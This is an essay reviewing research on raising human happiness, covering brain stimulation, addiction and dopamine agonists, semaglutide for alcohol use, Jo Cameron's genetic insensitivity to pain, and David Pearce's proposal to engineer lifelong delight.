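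In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulation worked rather well. When he needed a new battery, Synofzik tested a range of settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports his ratings.

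| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control, which made him anxious again. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he said he felt fine. He asked Synofzik to turn the current up so that he could be a "little happier" over the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused.

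He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to vary so that they can experience good events as good. Someone who already feels 10 out of 10 on an ordinary day can't feel better when his daughter is born, or at least can't report it on that scale. But the man hadn't asked for 10, and a setting slightly above 3 volts might have raised his baseline and still left room for better and worse days. Testing each voltage for only a few minutes couldn't show whether it would.

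Synofzik and his colleagues also argued that doctors needn't exceed the normal therapeutic setting when a patient asks, since patients don't choose the settings on their heart pacemakers. Lone Frank, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, objects that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the man knew better than Synofzik how he felt, but he had no special knowledge of what he would do after a month of feeling that way.

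Portenoy's patient controlled her own current, and she couldn't keep it at a level she thought wise. Mania is another risk. Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman who had a manic episode after doctors stimulated the region of her nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. People in a manic state often feel very good while they spend their savings or stop sleeping, so a patient's satisfaction is least reliable as a guide to the right setting when the current is too high.

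Synofzik and his colleagues found nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier. They objected that its benefits were unproven, that it could do serious harm and that it was expensive. The stimulator costs about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. Cost is a weak reason for refusing this man, who already had the electrodes and would only have used up his $5,000 battery sooner. The risk of harm is a better reason, though a doctor could have tested for it by raising the setting slightly for a few weeks and asking the people the man lived with how he was sleeping and behaving. The patient soon stopped coming to his check-ups, so Synofzik never learned whether another doctor had turned up the stimulation.

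### Treating depression

Doctors who use electrodes to treat depression disagree about whether they should add pleasure. In 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse whose severe depression had resisted every other treatment. They stimulated area 25, a part of the cortex about the size of a fingertip that becomes active when people think of something sad. Nine volts at the electrode's lowest contact had no effect, but six volts at the next contact, half a millimetre higher, brought her a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. The calm vanished as soon as they turned off the current.

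In the patients who recovered, the lasting improvement came gradually and without euphoria. Mayberg thinks depression is an active source of mental pain, and that she removes the pain and brings her patients "from minus 10 to 0". One woman with a past alcohol problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that she wouldn't. Mayberg predicts that doctors who stimulate the reward system instead will have patients who demand more and more current.

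Schlaepfer does stimulate the reward system, because he believes that the central symptom of depression is an inability to feel pleasure. He says that none of his patients has developed even mild mania from stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in that system. When he turns the current up too high, they feel a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. If his report is accurate, the risk of euphoria depends heavily on where the electrode is, and Mayberg's warning may not apply to the medial forebrain bundle.

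His treatment could also work for a reason other than the one he gives. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews evidence that people with depression have impaired wanting and learning, while some of their conscious liking is surprisingly intact. If the current restored patients' motivation to do things they still enjoyed, they would do those things more often and become happier as a result, even if the current gave them no pleasure directly.

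The early successes have been hard to repeat. Mayberg and Lozano's first study, published in 2005, had only six patients, and Scientific American later reported that deep brain stimulation for depression had failed another trial. Researchers have also begun to test focused ultrasound, which sends sound waves through the skull to a small target and requires no surgery. If ultrasound ever changed mood as reliably as 4 volts did for the German man, doctors who refused to make healthy people happier could no longer cite the price of an operation and would need evidence about how the extra happiness affected people's lives.

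Such evidence can't come from how eagerly people use a device. Mayberg's first patient felt as if spring had come, though she had no button to press. Portenoy's patient pressed hers until her finger was raw. Her electrode stimulated her reward system very strongly without making her happy, and she ended up anxious and barely able to do anything else.

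## Drugs that change what people want

Drugs have altered the reward systems of far more people than electrodes have. Cocaine can create a powerful desire for more cocaine, and some medicines for Parkinson's disease can make patients want to gamble or shop. Both effects have ruined lives. The newer weight-loss drugs instead weaken people's desire for food, and perhaps for alcohol, and many patients are glad of the change.

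### A false signal of success

Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* that addictive drugs give the brain a false signal of a gain in fitness. Good feelings normally follow events that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as finding food. A drug produces these feelings by acting directly on the brain, bypassing the processes that normally detect whether anything good has happened. A forager who took such a drug might feel as if she had filled her basket even though it was empty.

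The pleasure can still have value even though it falsely signals a fitness benefit. Couples using contraception also get pleasure without the fitness benefit that explains why sex is pleasant, and few people think this makes their pleasure less valuable. Nesse and Berridge's argument therefore supports the objection from danger rather than the objection from source, because a forager who feels successful with an empty basket has less motivation to fill it.

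People safely take drugs for pain, coughs and anxiety all the time, even though the same reasoning suggests that blocking bad feelings should be dangerous, because they protect us. In *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, Nesse attributes this to the relatively small burden these defences place on us. Like the forager who runs from harmless rustles in the grass, we cough and worry more often than we need to, so blocking a single episode rarely does harm.

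Hagen and Tushingham object that nobody has empirically tested the idea that drugs hijack the reward system. They also doubt that such drugs are new, because our ancestors were exposed to potent psychoactive substances for hundreds of millions of years. The second objection is weaker against Nesse and Berridge, who were writing about pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection. Chewing a leaf delivers much less of a drug than injecting it does, and delivers it much more slowly.

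A false signal also can't fully explain addiction, since everyone who enjoys heroin receives that signal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites figures that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Among people prescribed opioids for pain, fewer than 4% go on to use them problematically.

### Wanting more without liking more

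Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory in 1993 to explain what happens to the vulnerable minority. It combines three findings:

1. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug can sensitise a person's dopamine system, so that the drug releases more dopamine than it used to.
2. Sensitisation lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
3. Dopamine produces wanting, not liking.

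The drug user will therefore want the drug more and more, even if she enjoys it no more than she did at first. Suppose an evening on the drug gives her 6 units of pleasure and an evening with friends gives her 8, and she initially wants each as much as she likes it. She will choose her friends. If sensitisation then raises her wanting for the drug from 6 to 20, she will choose the drug and get 2 fewer units of pleasure.

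The extra wanting comes in bursts, triggered by things she associates with the drug, such as a street corner or a vivid memory, and it is stronger when she is stressed or excited. Being somewhere the drug is unavailable can suppress it. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to as the plane nears its destination.

Robinson and Berridge describe a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder, the diagnosis for people who have lost control of their drinking, wanted alcohol more as the years passed. Their liking for it stayed high but did not grow. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

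Brain scans have given less consistent results. Some show addicted people releasing less dopamine than others, rather than more. Robinson and Berridge reply that people don't expect the drug in a laboratory, so the sensitised response may not appear there. Researchers have seen that response in cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not in a study without the equipment. This gives the explanation some independent support, though it could also be used to excuse any unwelcome result. Researchers still disagree about whether the theory covers heroin and other opioids. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does, but acknowledge that other researchers think opioids don't depend on dopamine in the same way.

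### Withdrawal, habit, self-control and choice

The main rival theory attributes addiction to distress. On this account, a drug first causes pleasure, and the body then produces an opposite, unpleasant reaction to restore balance. This reaction grows with each use, until people take the drug mainly to escape feeling terrible. Addiction would then be a lowered hedonic baseline, which the drug briefly raises.

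Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal, but they deny that this is the main cause of addiction. Cocaine is highly addictive although withdrawal from it is fairly mild. In one study, cocaine users showed no lasting disturbance of mood during 28 days without the drug. People also relapse months after withdrawal has ended. If the distress of withdrawal were the main cause of addiction, they should be cured by then.

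A second theory treats addiction as a habit that has become automatic. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating. Habit may explain that cigarette, but it doesn't explain how someone raises money or finds a new dealer when the old one disappears, because those problems are different every day.

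A third theory is that addiction results from weakened self-control, caused by changes in the front of the brain. Robinson and Berridge accept that this often contributes, and they think sensitised wanting makes poor self-control more dangerous.

Other critics deny that addiction is compulsive, since addicted people often refuse drugs when the incentives are good enough. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving man can turn down a meal, perhaps several times, but few people could do so at every opportunity. When he gives in, he still chooses to eat, though hunger has distorted his choice. Part of this dispute is about the word "compulsive", because both sides can agree that addicted people respond to incentives. The important question is how strong the urges are, and the critics haven't shown that they are no stronger than ordinary ones.

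These explanations can all apply to the same person. A drinker may crave wine when she passes a bar, pour it from habit when she gets home, and drink in the morning to stop her hands from shaking.

### Gambling as a side effect

People with Parkinson's disease lose the brain cells that produce dopamine. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, relieve the resulting movement problems by stimulating dopamine receptors. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to develop addictions, but some who take agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

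In the DOMINION study, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues measured how often this happens. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they randomly selected 3,090 patients attending scheduled appointments at specialist centres in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four disorders. A drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge gives the rates that Weintraub's team first presented at a conference.

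| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

The four rates in the first column add up to almost 21%, so some patients had more than one disorder. If the drugs caused the whole difference between the groups, they produced a disorder in about one patient in ten.

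DOMINION examined patients only once, and their doctors had chosen who took an agonist, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Later research makes that a less likely explanation. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of impulse control disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took agonists and 6.9% of 217 who did not. Sex and other medications had no influence, and age at diagnosis had little. Among 156 patients followed for two years, these signs became more common in those taking agonists. Parkinson's disease itself is probably not the explanation either, because Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found more of these symptoms in people taking agonists for hormonal disorders.

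Some evidence suggests that the urges weaken when patients stop taking the drug. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, people taking agonists reported most of these behaviours more often than people who had stopped. But patients who stop may differ from those who continue, so a better test would follow the same people before and after a dose reduction.

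#### What the drug reassigns

Agonists seem to change wanting more than liking. Some patients crave their other main medicine, L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine. They visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like L-dopa more than other patients do. In brain scans, the amount of dopamine the drug released was related to how compulsively they wanted it, but not to how much they liked it.

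An experiment on rats shows how wanting can become attached to something new. Researchers stimulated part of a rat's amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, whenever the rat came near a rod that gave it a mildly painful shock. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the one paired with stimulation and ignored the other.

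Nobody chooses what a patient on dopamine agonists will come to want. So many may turn to gambling partly because uncertainty increases wanting. Rats are more strongly attracted to a signal that food follows half the time than to one that food always follows, and a slot machine also pays out unpredictably. Some of the change may come from strengthening existing desires rather than creating new ones. Evolution already made people want food and sex, and a man who used to buy one lottery ticket a week might now buy fifty.

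### Drugs that weaken a want

Doctors can also use drugs to weaken a harmful want or to create a competing motive. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved only three medicines for alcohol use disorder: disulfiram, acamprosate and naltrexone (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*). Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink, which links alcohol with displeasure. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors. Because opioids increase liking at the brain's hedonic hotspots, naltrexone might make drinking less pleasant, but it could in principle dull other pleasures too.

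Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity unexpectedly reported losing interest in drinking. Researchers have since compared semaglutide with a placebo in three randomised trials of people with alcohol use disorder.

| Trial | People | Length | Fell more than with placebo | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose injection, 2025 | 48 | 9 weeks | Alcohol drunk in the laboratory, drinks per drinking day, heavy drinking days, weekly craving | Drinks per calendar day, number of drinking days |
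| Full-dose injection, 2026 | 108 | 26 weeks | Heavy drinking days | |
| Tablets, 2026 | 50 | 8 weeks | Drinks per drinking day, heavy drinking days, everyday craving | Craving in the laboratory |

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these. Participants received their favourite drink in a laboratory and could drink as they liked for two hours. Those on semaglutide drank less, though only 25 of the 48 participants provided complete data for this test. At home, the semaglutide group drank on as many days as the placebo group but had fewer drinks each time.

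Klausen's trial is the best evidence because it was the largest and longest. All the participants were obese, had sought treatment and were offered cognitive behavioural therapy. A nurse injected them while they wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones, so that the click of the semaglutide pen wouldn't reveal who was getting the drug. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjusting for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. The true difference could plausibly be from about two to nearly seven days a month.

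In the trial of semaglutide tablets, participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports that the drug didn't significantly reduce their craving in this test, although those taking it craved alcohol less in everyday life.

It isn't clear that semaglutide works by reducing the desire for alcohol. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that nausea or feeling full could also make people drink less. We would expect someone with a full stomach to stop after two glasses instead of five. But the reductions in everyday craving suggest an effect on wanting. So does an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug that weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues but didn't reduce heavy drinking days overall.

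#### Whether other pleasures fade

A drug that reduced the appeal of food, alcohol and cigarettes might also reduce the appeal of music and friends. There are hints of a broad effect. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on placebo. Cannabis use also fell in the trial of tablets, according to the medical reference service epocrates, though only 11 participants used cannabis at the start.

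But people have reasons to cut down on cigarettes and cannabis that don't apply to friends, and the numbers are tiny. Hendershot and colleagues asked about symptoms of depression every week and found no significant effect of the drug, which counts against a severe general loss of pleasure. This evidence is also weak, because only 24 people took the drug, in low doses and for nine weeks, and someone could enjoy music a little less without becoming depressed. To detect that, researchers would need to ask people before and during treatment how much they enjoy a range of things, and measure how much effort they make to get them.

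### What makes a change welcome

These drugs differ in whether people endorse their new wants. Klausen's participants had asked for help to drink less, whereas many addicted people crave a drug they sincerely want to quit. Berridge's distinction between incentive salience and cognitive desire explains how someone can be strongly drawn to a drug she has decided not to take.

Endorsement is a less reliable test when the drug affects the person's judgement. A man on a dopamine agonist may insist that he has just come to love roulette. We could give more weight to what he would have said before he took the drug, but people can also be wrong beforehand. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to cut down, so their participants had not set out to drink less, though some may have been pleased with the result. Endorsement is more convincing when a person gives it both before the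 change and after the change has worn off.

A second difference is how much else the drug changes. A narrower effect isn't always better. Addiction can be very narrow, and one want, if strengthened enough, can displace all the others. The rats that pursued only cocaine had one greatly strengthened want, which kept them from pursuing sugar. Weakening one want makes it easier to pursue the others, but a drug that weakens wants may weaken too many. If semaglutide reduced every want equally, a patient might drink less and also stop calling her friends.

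It also matters whether a change can be reversed. Sensitisation can last for years after someone gives up a drug. Nobody knows whether people who drink less on semaglutide continue to do so after they stop taking it. The effects of dopamine agonists seem easier to reverse, but lowering the dose won't recover money a patient has already gambled away, and he may not want to lower it while he is enjoying gambling. Before starting treatment, he could agree with his doctor that his wife will watch their bank account and that the doctor will lower the dose if she reports a problem.

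## People born with little pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a former special-needs teacher from Scotland, has probably had an unusual reward system since before birth, whereas electrodes and drugs alter one that has already developed normally. She has felt almost no pain, anxiety or fear. According to a profile quoted in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she didn't realise she was different from other people until she was 65. Her life offers evidence, which no drug trial has provided, about living for decades with very little distress.

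### A painless operation

When Cameron was 66, surgeons in Inverness removed a bone from the base of her thumb, a normally painful operation. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. The only painkiller she took after the operation was paracetamol, even when the anaesthetic in her arm had worn off. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes what doctors found in her history. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly degenerated hip that she said had never hurt. She had also broken a wrist painlessly, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. In an interview replayed in Science Friday's *What Can We Learn From A Woman Who Feels No Pain?*, she recalled planning to ask for pain relief in childbirth as soon as it hurt, and never needing to.

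At 70 she scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, and 0 on another for depression. She told the researchers that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. These scores show that she had no symptoms, but not how much pleasure she felt, since a contented person and an ecstatic one could both score 0.

When Habib's colleagues tested Cameron, painful heat bothered her hands and feet much less than it should have, but Neatorama's *The Painless Woman Experiencing the World Without Pain Fear or Anxiety* (2019) reports that she seemed to perceive some other kinds of pain normally. The popular description of her as a woman who feels no pain is therefore a little too strong.

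### Two genetic changes and one enzyme

Habib and colleagues traced her condition to an enzyme called FAAH. Their explanation has these steps:

1. The body makes anandamide, a fatty molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and helps to regulate pain, fear and anxiety.
2. FAAH breaks down anandamide and several related molecules.
3. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active.
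4. On one copy of chromosome 1, she also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA just beyond the FAAH gene. The missing stretch includes the start of a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT.
5. The two changes together leave her with too little working FAAH, so the molecules it should break down accumulate.

To test the last step, the researchers compared her blood with that of four other people.

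| Molecule (picomoles per millilitre) | Cameron | Average of the others | Does FAAH normally break it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anandamide | 2.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Oleoylethanolamine | 17.3 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Palmitoylethanolamide | 113.1 | 43.4 | Yes |
| 2-AG | 45 | 42.2 | Mostly not |

Only the three molecules that depend on FAAH to break them down were clearly raised, which is good evidence that her FAAH is underactive. This result doesn't show which of the three prevents her pain, or how much of each is in her brain.

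Cameron's son is also missing the stretch of DNA but doesn't have the common variant. He reports feeling less pain than most people, though more than she does. Her mother and daughter have the full stretch and feel pain normally. Since her mother doesn't have the deletion, Cameron probably inherited it from her father, who rarely needed painkillers, though it may have first arisen in her.

#### What FAAH-OUT does

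FAAH-OUT doesn't contain instructions for a protein, so in 2019 it wasn't clear why losing part of it should matter. For *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in human kidney cells. The cells then made about half as much of the RNA they need to produce FAAH.

The researchers found two likely reasons. First, the missing stretch contains an enhancer, a piece of DNA that increases the activity of a nearby gene. Disabling the enhancer alone reduced FAAH. Second, the RNA that cells copy from FAAH-OUT seems to protect the FAAH gene from methylation, the attachment of chemical tags that switch genes off. In the edited cells, methylation at the start of the FAAH gene rose from about 40% to about 65%.

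Mikaeili and colleagues also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. In Cameron's cells, 1,145 genes were more than twice or less than half as active as in the others. BDNF, which has been linked to protection from depression, was ten times as active, and ACKR3 was less than a tenth as active. The ACKR3 protein removes the body's own opioids, so having less of it might relieve pain. But these were skin cells, not brain cells, and any one woman will differ from four others in many ways unrelated to FAAH.

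### The limits of a single case

The common variant can't explain Cameron's condition by itself. James Cox, who worked on both studies, told the International Association for the Study of Pain that its frequency in the population is about 25%. The variant's effects also seem modest. Women with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain in a study reviewed in *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, but *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* found no significant link with anxiety or depression.

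In 2019 Cox knew of nobody else with both changes. An anonymous Twitter user later searched the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health data, and found a few people who seemed to have both but had no unusual resistance to pain. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 article about a group that Cameron's case inspired, reports this unpublished search. If the finding is right, the two changes are not enough to produce her condition, and may not be the cause at all. But the user could have misidentified the deletion, or these people could be insensitive to pain without their records showing it, since Cameron herself overlooked her own insensitivity for 65 years.

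The scientists who study Cameron have wondered whether her temperament also owes something to upbringing or other genes, according to *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a summary of Ariel Levy's *New Yorker* profile of her.

### Burns, broken bones and forgotten words

Cameron often didn't notice she was burning until she smelled her own flesh. William Haseltine's *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* recounts how she broke her arm roller-skating as a child and didn't know until her mother saw it hanging strangely. She told Habib's team that her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar, and in a laboratory test her skin cells closed a gap faster than other women's. Doctors who examined her found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands, although Astral Codex Ten calls her accidents with stoves very mild and says she heals without scars.

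She has also long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence or where she put her keys. These may be part of her condition, since animal studies have linked low FAAH activity to poor short-term memory, though many people in their sixties have similar lapses. Morphine made her vomit for two days, a reaction researchers have also linked to FAAH variants.

Some people will find Cameron's response to grief more troubling than her burns. After her first husband, who had bipolar disorder, died by suicide, she was back at work the day after the funeral. She said that horrible things happen, and that when you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else. By Astral Codex Ten's account, she is a warm person who was known for her patience with very difficult pupils, gets on well with her children, goes to protests and cries at sad films. The objection that her condition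 is dangerous therefore has little force here. Someone who thinks people should feel lasting sorrow after a death may still believe that something is missing, even if Cameron and everyone around her are better off without it.

### Children with no warning at all

Cameron's injuries are minor compared with those of people with congenital insensitivity to pain. One cause is the loss of the gene SCN9A. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explains that this gene encodes a sodium channel, a pore in sensory neurons that amplifies small changes in voltage until the neuron fires. Without a working channel, an injury sends no pain signal to the brain. Cameron's pain-sensing neurons appear to be intact, but something dampens their activity.

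*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin sisters aged 15, 5 and 3 who had mutations in SCN9A. They had burns, broken bones, bone infections and missing toes. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. Swelling revealed one sister's broken shoulder, and a limp revealed another's broken shin. The girls could feel a light touch and a pinprick without pain, so they still had information about what was happening to their bodies.

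Pain normally prevents or limits these injuries in several ways. It makes a child pull her hand off a stove, teaches her to avoid stoves, stops her from walking on a broken leg and sends her to an adult for help. A girl who feels no pain may burn her hand, keep using it all afternoon and burn it again the next week. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* explains that such injuries accumulate and help shorten affected children's lives. Supervision can partly replace the missing warning. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a case report from Hebron, conclude that patients can live longer with careful medical attention.

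A painless alarm would be a better substitute for pain if people obeyed it. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, discusses the biologist Richard Dawkins's question of why injuries cause agony when the brain could raise a little red flag instead. Dawkins answers that an animal with other priorities could overrule the flag, and natural selection disfavours animals that overrule warnings of damage. The leprosy patients who ignored Paul Brand's pressure sensors, and switched them off when he made the signals painful, fit this explanation. It doesn't follow that a warning has to hurt as much as it does now. Cameron gets by with far less pain than most people, though her scars suggest that a little more might have protected her from some injuries.

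### Cheerful temperaments and twins

Some people are lastingly cheerful, energetic and confident without any known genetic deletion. Psychiatrists call this temperament hyperthymic, and David Pearce and his allies hope to make it universal. Renstrom opposes that plan and doubts that people in constant near-bliss would keep a sense of social responsibility. Hyperthymic people are more relevant to this doubt than Cameron is, because their mood seems high rather than merely free of distress. But they are hard to draw conclusions from, because psychiatrists disagree about how far the temperament is related to bipolar disorder. Confidence and a small need for sleep might help a woman start three businesses, and also lead her to borrow too much for them.

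People's genes also affect their mood within the ordinary range. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of what varies between people. If wellbeing scores have a correlation of 0.4 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population. Twin studies of wellbeing commonly give figures between about 30% and 50%. These figures are too high if families treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Studies that examine DNA directly have accounted for a much smaller share of the variation, and they find many variants with tiny effects rather than a few powerful ones.

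A heritability of 40% describes differences between people in their present circumstances, not how much of any one person's happiness is fixed. A new treatment could make everyone happier without changing the heritability. Given this figure, most people's baseline happiness probably depends on many small influences, so someone who wanted to raise it genetically would likely have to alter many genes or find a rare one with an unusually large effect. Cameron's deletion attracted attention because it appeared to have such an effect.

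### Trying to copy Cameron

Blocking FAAH with a drug is the obvious way to try to copy Cameron's condition. Pfizer tested one such drug, PF-04457845, on people with painful osteoarthritis of the knee, and Mikaeili and colleagues report that it didn't relieve their pain effectively. The drug raised anandamide about tenfold, according to The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026). Cameron had painless arthritis with anandamide only about 70% above the comparison group's, so the amount in her blood can't fully explain her lack of pain. Mikaeili and colleagues think the failure could be specific to that drug or that type of pain. A trial of knee pain also can't show whether blocking FAAH would reduce anxiety.

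In 2016, a French trial tested another FAAH inhibitor, BIA 10-2474. Astral Codex Ten reports that one of the 90 participants died and five were hospitalized. Mikaeili and colleagues attribute the brain damage to the drug's off-target effects, meaning its effects on proteins other than FAAH. The US Food and Drug Administration also concluded that the danger was specific to this drug, and other companies had tested FAAH inhibitors without such harm. Astral Codex Ten found nobody who claimed to know exactly what went wrong. The death is therefore weak evidence against blocking FAAH, but it shows that a drug can be deadly even when its intended target seems safe.

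Other researchers are trying to reproduce the loss of SCN9A. Drug Development & Delivery's *New Preclinical Data From Encoded Therapeutics Demonstrate Therapeutic Potential* reports the company's announcement that a single dose of gene therapy strongly reduced the gene's activity in nonhuman primates. The company intends it for chronic pain that nothing else relieves. For these patients, relief may be worth losing some of the protection that pain provides, but a lasting treatment that worked too well could leave an adult as unprotected as the Bedouin sisters.

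#### The Far Out Initiative

The Far Out Initiative, a small biotechnology company that Michael Sparks founded in 2023, had the most ambitious plan. It wanted to use small rings of DNA to silence FAAH and FAAH-OUT in adults, and to breed farm animals that shared Cameron's resistance to suffering. In May 2026 it announced that it had abandoned the plan. Its reasons included the failure of Pfizer's drug, the Biobank search and the difficulty of getting the DNA into cells. It also argued that Cameron's brain had developed under altered chemistry from the start, so no treatment could give an adult the same condition. This could plausibly explain why the drug failed, but nobody has tested it.

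The company now plans to aim focused ultrasound at four brain circuits that it associates with chronic suffering, including one for sustained anxiety. It wants to quiet these circuits when there is no threat but keep their response to real threats, which would avoid the sisters' problem if it worked. The company is seeking $100,000, mainly to support its founder and recruit partners for about a year, so a treatment is still a long way off.

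### How high a baseline can go

Cameron's case shows that a person can work, raise children and care about politics with almost no anxiety and very little pain, but not that most people could. Doctors discovered her because she had lived long enough to need an operation on her thumb. They would never have found anyone with the same genes who died in childhood of an unnoticed injury. Cameron also had modern hospitals and a mother who noticed her injured arm. Without them, a painless infected burn could have killed her. That danger may partly answer Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why the rest of us did not evolve to be like her.

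Cameron may not have a raised baseline at all. Suppose most people feel −5 when they burn a hand and +5 when their children visit. Raising the baseline by 5 would change these to 0 and 10, keeping the difference at 10. Cameron may instead feel 0 and 5, which would halve the difference and give her less reason to avoid burns. To find out, researchers would have to measure her pleasures as carefully as they measured her pain. Until then, her case supports removing much of the distress felt by people who have other ways of noticing danger, but it can't show that anyone could function in permanent delight.

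## David Pearce's plan to raise the baseline of happiness

The British philosopher David Pearce wants lifelong delight to become ordinary. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. Differences between degrees of happiness would then guide behaviour, as the difference between pleasure and pain does now. Pearce expects the last unpleasant experience on Earth to occur before the year 4000, perhaps as a minor pain in an obscure sea creature. He later added many replies to objections, which contain much of his argument.

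### Suffering that served our genes

Like Nesse, Pearce thinks sadness, anxiety and discontent often helped our ancestors reproduce. Nesse concludes that we should find out what a bad feeling does before removing it. Pearce stresses that what helps our genes spread can be bad for us, and he sees no reason for us to keep suffering to spread them.

He also thinks that improving people's circumstances can't make them happy for long, because they adapt. He imagines virtual worlds that give people anything they wish for, and predicts that boredom and angst would eventually return because their brains wouldn't have changed. If so, Nozick's experience machine would be a poor source of lasting pleasure unless it also altered the user's mood. Pearce probably overstates the point, since people adapt to some changes much more fully than to others, but he needs only the weaker claim that better circumstances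 won't abolish suffering.

### From pills to genes

The manifesto proposes roughly these steps:

1. Develop drugs that lift mood slowly and lastingly.
2. Increase the number of dopamine cells in the brain's reward system, weaken the feedback that restrains them, and strengthen serotonin, another chemical messenger, at the same time.
3. Make similar changes by gene therapy, first in people already alive and then in embryos, so that children inherit them.
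4. Rewire the connections between emotion and thought, so that people take pleasure in what they would like to care about.

Pearce's model for the first step is iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug of the early 1950s that made many patients unusually cheerful after a few weeks. He considers the delay an advantage, because people binge on drugs that reward them within seconds. He suggests that crack cocaine would be a much smaller problem if the rush arrived ten days after the dose.

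The fourth step is a form of reassigning. A musician might add connections between her pleasure system and the parts of her brain involved in appreciating music. A couple might arrange to find each other's company uniquely fulfilling for life, which would prevent the kind of desertion that Pearce blames on our genes.

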